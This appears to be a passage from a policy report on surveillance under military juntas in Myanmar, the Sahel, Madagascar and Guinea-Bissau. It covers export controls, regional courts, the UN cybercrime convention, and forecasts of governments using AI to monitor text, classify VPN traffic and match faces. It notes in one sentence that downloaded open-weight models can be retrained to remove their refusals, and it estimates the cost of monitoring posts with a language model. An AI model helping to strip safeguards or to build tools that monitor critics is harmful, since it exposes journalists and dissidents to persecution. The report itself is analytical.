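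The EU's AI Act does not stop European companies from selling juntas surveillance systems that are banned in the EU, provided that the systems stay outside it. Since February 2025 the Act has banned building face databases by indiscriminately collecting images from the internet or camera footage, among other uses of AI. It also bars police from identifying people in public by live face recognition, with exceptions for serious crimes and threats. But it applies only to systems sold or used in the EU, or whose output is used there. In 2023 the European Parliament proposed to stop companies based in the EU from selling prohibited systems abroad, but the final text left that out.

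Country sanctions are stricter. The Myanmar rules of April 2018 required prior authorisation for interception equipment, and governments had to refuse it where they had reasonable grounds to expect the equipment to be used for repression. The rules came two months too late to stop the delivery to Telenor, but they blocked the updates. They worked because Telenor and Utimaco were European companies with a lot to lose by breaking them.

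The same approach is weaker against suppliers elsewhere. In January 2025 the United States put the army-linked operator Mytel on its Entity List for providing surveillance services to the junta. By then the nationwide VPN blocking supplied by Geedge had been running for seven months. Justice For Myanmar has called for sanctions on Geedge itself, but these would hurt the company only to the extent that it relies on Western parts, banks or customers.

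China has no equivalent rule. Its Export Control Law of 2020 requires officials to consider national security, treaty obligations, the end user and the end use, but it does not list repression as a ground for refusal. China also does not belong to the Wassenaar Arrangement, in which mostly Western states agree on common lists of controlled goods. Western controls have therefore delayed some projects and raised costs, but these governments can still buy from China.

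### Niger's interception equipment

Poor equipment can limit surveillance even when a foreign supplier is willing to provide it. According to the Media Foundation for West Africa, LSi Africa, an online outlet based in France, reported in early May 2025 that Niger had quietly ended intelligence cooperation with Russia and Turkey because their equipment was ineffective. ADF Magazine's *Niger suspends surveillance services from Russia, Turkey* (2025) reports that the quality of phone interception had particularly annoyed Niger's external intelligence agency.

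With the active support of the telecom regulator, the agency then turned to a Moroccan company, which placed equipment in key parts of Niamey. That deal collapsed too. According to West Africa Weekly's *Niger Ends Intelligence Partnership with Morocco Over Suspected French Infiltration*, investigators judged that the Moroccan system fell short of operational standards and then discovered that the company had links to a private French intelligence contractor. A senior official said the agency had dismantled the whole system overnight. The outlet reported that Niger might have almost no technical surveillance left. The presidential guard sent plainclothes men on foot and on motorcycles to watch the embassy district and other sensitive areas from midnight to dawn.

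If the story is accurate, failed equipment delayed phone surveillance and led the government to rely more on patrols and informers. The junta's foreign policy prolonged the delay because it had ruled out French technology and other companies with links to France.

The evidence is thin, though. Most accounts lead back to LSi Africa or to unnamed officials, and ADF Magazine belongs to the US military's Africa Command, whose troops Niger had expelled the year before. The authorities arrested three radio journalists in Agadez for relaying the report, rearrested them after a judge freed them, and later accused them of undermining national defence, according to the Committee to Protect Journalists' *Hamid Mahmoud*. The arrests show that the subject is sensitive, but a government might react the same way to a false story. In May 2026 Niger suspended LSi Africa and eight other French outlets, according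 to the committee's *Niger suspends 9 French media outlets for alleged public order threat* (2026).

Later reports also suggest that any break was partial or short. All Eyes on Wagner's *In Niamey, the nighttime attack that reveals Russian involvement* (2026) cites sources who place members of Africa Corps, Russia's military force on the continent, in villas near the agency's headquarters and say the force and the agency cooperated directly. In June 2026 Tiani visited Ankara, where President Erdoğan said they had discussed close cooperation in military training and intelligence, according to an AFP story on SpaceWar. Intelligence cooperation could mean drones or training without telephone interception, so these reports do not disprove the original one.

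The delay before Myanmar's nationwide VPN block is better documented and supports the same conclusion. A state as poor as Niger could take much longer to impose such a block. Such delays offer journalists little protection, however, because anyone can read what they post.

### What users can do

People under these governments protect themselves mainly by using connections the state does not control, hiding their traffic, or saying less. Satellite links bypass local operators, so Myanmar's army confiscates terminals when it finds them, and armed groups want to control them. But a satellite company can switch off terminals, as SpaceX did near the scam compounds, and a government that licenses the service can attach conditions. Niger licensed Starlink in 2024, which gives officials a company to negotiate with.

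VPNs hide from the phone company which sites a person visits, but not that the phone is online or where it is. Myanmar's blocking of VPNs reduced Facebook use but did not end it, and the authorities are still trying to block them. During the election period they blocked 93% of independent media websites, according to figures the Myanmar Internet Project cites. A VPN does not protect against phone searches at checkpoints, so it works best for people who rarely travel.

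Silence is probably the most common precaution and the hardest to measure. The 474 Myanmar organisations that complained about Telenor remain anonymous. Some of the company's former employees feared exposure so much that they refused to speak to its auditor, even over an encrypted channel or under a pseudonym. Saying less protects the individual, but speech offences are also meant to make people say less. A fall in arrests might mean that the police see less or that people have stopped writing, and outsiders can hardly tell which.

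### Regional courts and treaties

The court of ECOWAS, the West African regional bloc, has been unusually accessible to people challenging internet shutdowns. Since 2005 individuals have been able to sue member states there without first taking their case through their national courts. In June 2020 the court ruled that Togo had violated freedom of expression by cutting the internet during protests in 2017, because no national law provided for the shutdown. It awarded each plaintiff two million CFA francs. In 2022 it ruled against Nigeria's seven-month suspension of Twitter, in October 2023 against Guinea's restrictions of 2020, and in May 2025 against Senegal's shutdowns of 2023.

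These judgments, all against civilian governments, came between one and three years after the events, so they stopped none of the shutdowns in question. Less than a month after the ruling against Guinea, that country's junta restricted access to the main social networks for about three months. A junta could also easily meet the first requirement in the Togo ruling, a law authorizing the shutdown, by issuing one by decree. The court would still have to consider whether the shutdown served a legitimate aim and was proportionate, which would be harder for a government to defend.

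Mali, Burkina Faso and Niger left ECOWAS on 29 January 2025, so its court can no longer take new cases about measures they adopted after that date. This loss matters less in practice because Niger's junta had already ignored the court's December 2023 order to release the deposed president, Mohamed Bazoum. A UN panel on arbitrary detention has since found the detention of both Bazoum and the activist Moussa Tchangari arbitrary, in opinions of February 2025 and May 2026, but both remain in custody, according to Human Rights Watch's *Niger 3 years of military rule deepens human rights crisis* (2026).

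By 2021, the three states had also agreed to let individuals sue them at the African Court on Human and Peoples' Rights. The court normally requires plaintiffs to try their national courts first, which takes time and exposes them to the authorities. In August 2026 the three also began leaving the International Criminal Court, according to a headline in the University of Portsmouth's *Update 31 August 2026* (2026). Domestic courts have been slightly more effective, but slow. Thailand's Constitutional Court struck down the penalties for ignoring a junta summons only after six years. Courts in the supplier's country may matter more, because a company such as Telenor has to obey Norwegian judges.

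The UN Convention against Cybercrime, the newest treaty, extends surveillance powers more than it restrains them. It opened for signature in Hanoi in October 2025 and takes effect 90 days after the fortieth state ratifies it. Member states must give their authorities the power to collect traffic data in real time and, for serious offences that each state chooses, to intercept content. They must also help one another gather electronic evidence of any serious crime, defined as one with a maximum sentence of at least four years.

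Under that threshold, Niger's offence of spreading data likely to disturb public order, which carries up to five years in prison, would count as serious, but online defamation, which carries up to three, would not. If Niger joined the treaty, it could use the public-order offence to ask another member for a journalist's messages.

The convention requires states to protect human rights and respect proportionality, and forbids them from using it to suppress fundamental rights. It also mentions independent review, legal remedies, and limits on scope and duration. But it leaves each state to provide these safeguards through its own law and only "as appropriate", and in Niger, Tiani makes the law by decree. The more useful protection is probably the right of a country that receives a request to refuse it. It may do so if it has substantial grounds to believe that the request aims to punish someone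 for their political opinions, or if the act is not a crime under its own law. France could use either ground to refuse a request for an exiled editor's emails. An exile who lives in a country friendly to the junta, or whose email provider is based in one, would have much less protection.

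## Forecasts for AI-enabled surveillance

Governments will adopt AI surveillance tools at different speeds, so each tool needs its own forecast. A junta can follow an exile's public posts without the foreign company or court it may need to obtain the same person's emails, and a language model (software trained to read and write text) can sort millions of these posts. Using AI to distinguish VPN traffic from ordinary traffic, or to match faces against an identity register, takes much more equipment, while reading number plates takes more than sorting posts but less than those two.

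### What each use requires

| Use | Legal power | Data | Equipment | Staff | Cheapest substitute without AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting text with a language model | None for public posts; a search or interception power for private messages | Posts, or messages from seized phones | One server, or a paid online service | A few programmers, and people to read what the model flags | Informers and keyword searches |
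| Classifying internet traffic | Power over operators, through a licence or telecom act | A copy of each operator's traffic | Inspection machines in the operators' data centres | Network engineers and a vendor that supplies updates | Blocking addresses, cutting service, searching phones |
| Reading number plates | Ordinary police or road law | A vehicle register and a wanted list | Roadside cameras with power and a network link | Operators, and patrols to stop cars | Officers at roadblocks with a paper list |
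| Matching faces | An identity law, and an exemption from any data protection law | Photographs tied to names in one register | Cameras, storage, fast links and matching servers | Analysts to check matches, and patrols | Looking up an identity card number |

Text is the cheapest kind of data to monitor with AI. Suppose a ministry collects a million public posts a day, each about 100 tokens long (a token is a word or part of one). A server that processes 5,000 tokens a second, a modest rate for a small model, would finish in about five and a half hours. If the model wrongly flagged 1% of the posts, staff would have 10,000 false alarms to check, which 20 people could do in a day if each read 500. The ministry could reduce this work by checking only accounts with large audiences.

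Collecting the posts is harder than sorting them. Platforms restrict automated copying, and WhatsApp encrypts messages, so to read them officials have to join a group, recruit someone in it or seize a phone. Many people in the Sahel also send voice messages in languages such as Bambara and Zarma, which speech software handles much worse than French. But most of the journalists on trial in Niger and Mali published under their own names, and prosecutors found them without AI.

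Number plates are easy for software to read because they are designed to be legible, and an officer can confirm a match at a glance. Plate recognition still needs an accurate vehicle register and a patrol close enough to stop the car. It works less well in cities such as Ouagadougou, where much of the traffic is motorbikes.

Antananarivo, the capital of Madagascar, already has much of the equipment for AI-enabled surveillance. Hundreds of cameras feed the central police station, and the gendarmerie, the presidency and the telecom regulator run their own networks, according to allAfrica's *Madagascar* (2026). Police use the cameras to investigate hit-and-run accidents and manage protests, but need an order from the prosecutor to view or extract footage as evidence. Officers can do all this by watching recordings, without AI. The cameras don't always identify drivers, and in 112 of the 162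 hit-and-run cases recorded from January to June 2026, complainants had to file without a driver the police could trace.

Myanmar took almost two years to go from its first trial of traffic classification to nationwide blocking, and the system needs regular updates. Face matching takes even longer because a government has to build the register first. Even in Myanmar, identity checks rely mostly on typed card numbers.

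A neighbourhood official can do part of the same job with a phone. In July 2026, after a wave of child disappearances, the authorities told the heads of Antananarivo's *fokontany* (neighbourhood units) to report suspicious people. One of them said he would photograph newcomers who had no certificate from their previous neighbourhood, allAfrica reports. It also reports that Madagascar is preparing a biometric voter register for elections in 2027. The register could cut duplicate registrations, but it could also supply the named biometric records needed for face or fingerprint searches, unless the law keeps the police out of it.

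### Language models that monitor and censor

Most of the public evidence of governments using language models for surveillance concerns China. OpenAI said in a February 2025 misuse report that it had banned ChatGPT accounts used to debug code and write sales material for a monitoring tool. The tool was supposed to collect posts about protests in Western countries from platforms such as X and Facebook and send reports to the Chinese authorities. OpenAI could not confirm that anyone had used it that way. The tool appeared to run on other models, including a version of Llama, which Meta lets anyone download.

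An OpenAI report from October 2025 described users with apparent links to Chinese government bodies. One asked for help designing a tool to scan social media for political, ethnic and religious content. Another asked for a proposal for a system that would compare travel bookings with police records to warn of movements by Uyghurs. These requests show what officials or their contractors wanted, but not that either system was built.

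In March 2025 TechCrunch reported on a leaked dataset of 133,000 text examples, which a researcher had found on an unsecured server in China. The files contained instructions for a language model to flag sensitive material, giving the highest priority to subjects such as pollution, financial fraud and labour disputes. The latest entries dated from December 2024. Nobody has established who built the system, but the files mentioned "public opinion work", a phrase that usually refers to censorship and propaganda.

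Keyword filters miss irony, misspellings and stories that never name their subject. A language model can catch some of these, so a censor can find a complaint about a corrupt policeman even when the writer avoids every banned word. The model also makes new kinds of errors, and may flag a joke or quotation that a human reader would ignore.

Elected governments are also interested in AI-enabled surveillance. The Guardian and the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 reported in 2025 that an Israeli military intelligence unit was training a language model on intercepted Palestinian conversations. There is no comparable public evidence about any of the coup governments discussed here. AI companies can detect misuse only on their own servers, so their reports would not cover a ministry that runs a model on its own servers.

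### Why suppliers can refuse less

Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it without the developer's permission. A company that keeps its model on its own servers can read requests, close accounts or train the model to refuse certain tasks. Once a ministry has downloaded a model, the developer cannot see the ministry's requests or switch the model off. Programmers can also retrain it to remove its refusals. Some licences forbid surveillance, but a foreign developer could hardly enforce them against a government.

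Telenor left interception equipment switched off in Myanmar, and it was useless until the supplier updated it. A language model keeps working without updates, and officials can add new names or slang to its instructions themselves.

The machine learning researcher Sebastian Raschka, in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), finds that the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by months. That lag matters little for sorting posts, since the Chinese dataset dates from 2024 and models from that time were apparently good enough for someone to build a censorship system around them. The best closed models might still be better at handling rare languages or identifying who is behind an anonymous account.

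When a closed supplier refuses a buyer, it has some effect, but the buyer can often go elsewhere. OpenAI reported in February 2026 that ChatGPT had refused to plan a smear campaign against the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi for a user linked to Chinese law enforcement. The user later asked for help editing status reports, which indicated that the campaign had gone ahead without ChatGPT. Microsoft cut off some services to the Israeli unit in September 2025, after reports that the unit stored intercepted calls on Microsoft's servers. The Guardian's sources said the unit planned to move the data to Amazon.

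AI surveillance can still be limited by restricting access to chips, electricity and people who can run a server. Almost any government, including Niger's, can run one server to process text. Fewer can filter a whole country's traffic, and a supplier's refusal or an export control can still delay such a project for a year or more.

### What the three views predict

If rulers want AI surveillance tools for war, they should adopt them first where they face insurgents, and juntas at peace should show little interest. If the loss of parliaments and courts matters most, legal surveillance powers and the use of these tools should grow fastest where no elected official can object. If equipment, money and inherited law matter more, purchases should follow loans, unrest and vendors' sales efforts, regardless of who votes on the laws, and the poorest states should buy least.

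These predictions differ fairly clearly for two recent coups. Soldiers took power in Madagascar in October 2025 and in Guinea-Bissau the following month, and neither country faces an insurgency like the Sahel's. Madagascar's new ruler, Colonel Michael Randrianirina, suspended several institutions but left the elected National Assembly in place. In Guinea-Bissau, President Umaro Sissoco Embaló had already dissolved parliament in December 2023, and the officers who overthrew him appointed a transitional council.

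### Madagascar: a bill the deputies postponed

Randrianirina came to power after weeks of youth protests in which freedom of expression was a central demand. By June 2026 his communication minister was announcing a law on social media to protect "Malagasy values" and fight harassment, defamation and disinformation. The minister complained mostly about insults to the people in power, according to allAfrica. In July the cabinet decided to block obscene websites to protect public order, allAfrica reports.

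The government then sent the Assembly a 96-article cybercrime bill and a related telecom bill. The cybercrime bill would create a digital police unit, the Upin. Article 75 would give the unit direct technical access, 24 hours a day, to the systems of phone companies, internet providers, registration centres and any other body whose data it needs. This access would cover subscribers' identities, traffic data and, in some cases, content. A company that refused without good reason would face a fine of 100 to 500 million ariary (roughly $22,000 to $110,000).

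The bill has better safeguards than most of the rules that Myanmar's or Niger's generals wrote. According to allAfrica, a tamper-proof log must record which officer viewed what data, when and for which case. The unit must report any access to traffic or content to a prosecutor or investigating judge within 24 hours, and they can stop the access or order the data destroyed. But that review comes after officers have seen the data, and the log helps only if someone independent reads it.

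Article 17 sets a prison term of two to five years for knowingly taking part in a coordinated network that manipulates information, through fake accounts or "any other" method, to commit or help commit an offence under the law. The required link to another offence makes this narrower than Niger's public-order clause. Much of the rest of the bill covers fraud, sexual extortion and the online abuse of children, so the government did not write it only to control its critics.

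On 4 September 2026 the deputies postponed the vote on both bills, saying they needed more time. The speaker, Siteny Randrialasoloniaiko, said he did not dare imagine what would have happened in the country had they gone ahead, according to allAfrica. Mandimbisoa R. (2026) reports in *Assemblée nationale : seul deux projets de loi sur sept adoptés* that they also postponed a bill to ratify the UN cybercrime convention. The two main bills were not on the next session's list of 17, according to allAfrica, and the government withdrew both in November.

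The government gave commercial reasons for withdrawing the telecom bill. According to allAfrica, the prime minister's office wanted clearer competition rules after a committee amended the text. allAfrica also reports that the government has since sent the Assembly a new version with 150 articles, which would end exclusive rights in the sector and includes rules on hosting data collected in Madagascar. The cybercrime bill had not become law by early December.

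The purchases that became public in the first year were small. allAfrica reports that customs officers received cameras meant to deter corruption. It also reports that France is to supply the armed forces with about 100 drones by the end of 2026 under an agreement signed in October, and that eight soldiers are learning to fly and maintain them. The military could use the drones to watch a crowd or a smuggling route, but they are ordinary military equipment, and neither purchase needed a new law.

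### Guinea-Bissau: control without digital law

The junta in Guinea-Bissau promised to hold elections within a year. On the first anniversary of the coup, the junta's leader, General Horta Inta-a, set them by decree for 26 November 2028, saying the money and technical conditions were lacking (Sambu, *Guinea-Bissau’s military junta postpones elections until 2028*, 2026). In August, voters had approved a constitution that gives the president more power and shrinks parliament, in a referendum the opposition wanted people to boycott (Euronews, *Guinea-Bissau to vote on handing more powers to president*, 2026). In November, the authorities allowed parties to hold internal meetings and congresses again but kept other political restrictions (AfricaLog, *Guinée-Bissau : Les autorités militaires bissau-guinéennes lèvent partiellement les restrictions politiques*, 2026).

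No new law on cybercrime, telecoms or personal data, and no purchase of surveillance equipment, is publicly known from that first year. Secret contracts are possible, but in a poor country of about two million people, a ban on rallies and an order keeping Embaló abroad may give the officers most of what they want. Embaló's government had already expelled Portuguese news organisations in August 2025, when no parliament was sitting, so the coup removed less press freedom and parliamentary oversight than it might have.

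The view that institutions are decisive fits Madagascar, where parliament, unlike Guinea-Bissau's, was still sitting and delayed a law that an appointed council would probably have passed. As the speaker's remark suggests, the deputies may have acted more from fear of new protests than from conviction, but protesters had an elected house to press. The view fits Guinea-Bissau poorly, because no elected body stood in the way there, yet the officers issued no known digital rules. The supply view predicts that outcome and Madagascar's modest purchases, but it does not explain the postponed vote. The security view fits Guinea-Bissau, but it cannot easily explain why Madagascar's government, which faced no insurgency, asked for permanent access to everyone's phone records.

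### Six forecasts to the end of 2028

The probabilities below are judgements, because there are too few comparable coups to fit a statistical model. "The nine governments" are those of the seven countries covered so far, plus Madagascar and Guinea-Bissau.

| Forecast for 31 December 2028 | Probability (judgement) | What would show it wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Published evidence shows officials in Mali, Burkina Faso, Niger or Myanmar using a language model to monitor posts or messages | 75% | No official statement, contract, leaked file, court record or company report shows this |
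| No government in Mali, Burkina Faso or Niger has blocked most popular VPNs nationwide for six months in a row | 80% | Network measurements find such a block on the main operators of one country |
| None of those three governments runs live face searches against a national identity register in three or more cities | 90% | Contracts, technical files or court records show a working system |
| Chinese companies supply more than half of the camera networks and traffic filters that the nine governments are newly shown to have bought since December 2026 | 70% | Half or more come from elsewhere; with fewer than four known purchases, the forecast is void |
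| Madagascar has not enacted permanent police access to operators' data | 65% | The official gazette publishes a law with article 75 or an equivalent |
| Thailand, Egypt, Gabon and Myanmar all keep the main powers in their current cybercrime or social media laws | 90% | One of them repeals those powers without re-enacting them elsewhere |

AI monitoring of text will probably come first because it needs no new law, hardly any money and no supplier's consent. Myanmar already has a committee with orders to watch social media around the clock, and exile groups regularly obtain leaked files that could reveal its use of AI. The main doubt is whether such use will be discovered, because a clerk who pastes posts into a downloaded model leaves little trace. The forecast could therefore fail for lack of evidence even if the practice were common.

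Myanmar was slow to block VPNs, and the three Sahel governments have less money, weaker networks and control of much less territory, so they will probably not impose a lasting VPN block. The estimated probability of no lasting block is 80% rather than 95% because Geedge could sell them a finished product, and a single loan or grant from an ally could quickly make a block more feasible.

Face matching is the hardest capability to put in place. Niger's cabinet took up a national biometric agency only in April 2026, and a register takes years to fill. A camera project with some face recognition in one capital is quite likely in one of the three countries and would not contradict the forecast. A system in several cities by 2028 would be good evidence that equipment and credit now arrive faster than past projects suggest.

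The trade studies and the usual terms of Chinese loans both point to China as the likely supplier of surveillance technology, although Egypt and Niger have turned to companies elsewhere. This evidence does not apply to language models, which governments do not have to buy. If officials use one, it will probably also be Chinese, since Chinese laboratories publish the best open-weight models.

The forecast for Madagascar is the least certain. Its deputies have already refused to rush the bill, and elections due in 2027 should make them careful. But a new Assembly loyal to Randrianirina could pass the current text within a few weeks, as Egypt's House did with its own bill in 2018. The forecast would still hold if the Assembly passed a revised bill that required a judge's approval before officers see any data, and that outcome would best support the view that legislatures matter.

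The last forecast is based on how rarely such laws are repealed. Thai parties that agreed on little else voted together to cancel military orders but left the Computer Crimes Act alone. Gabon's law lets an emergency judge suspend a platform for up to 72 hours and allows fines of up to 85,500 dollars for hosts, according to Ncube (2026), in *Gabon Social Media Law Allows 72-Hour Blocks*. A 72-hour suspension is far milder than the eight-month ban the regulator imposed, so moderate deputies have less reason to reopen the law.

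Guinea-Bissau's election will come too late to add to this evidence. The vote is due five weeks before the forecasts expire, and the transitional president and prime minister are both allowed to stand, according to RTP's *Guiné-Bissau. Aprovada alteração que permite candidatura de PR e PM interinos* (2026).
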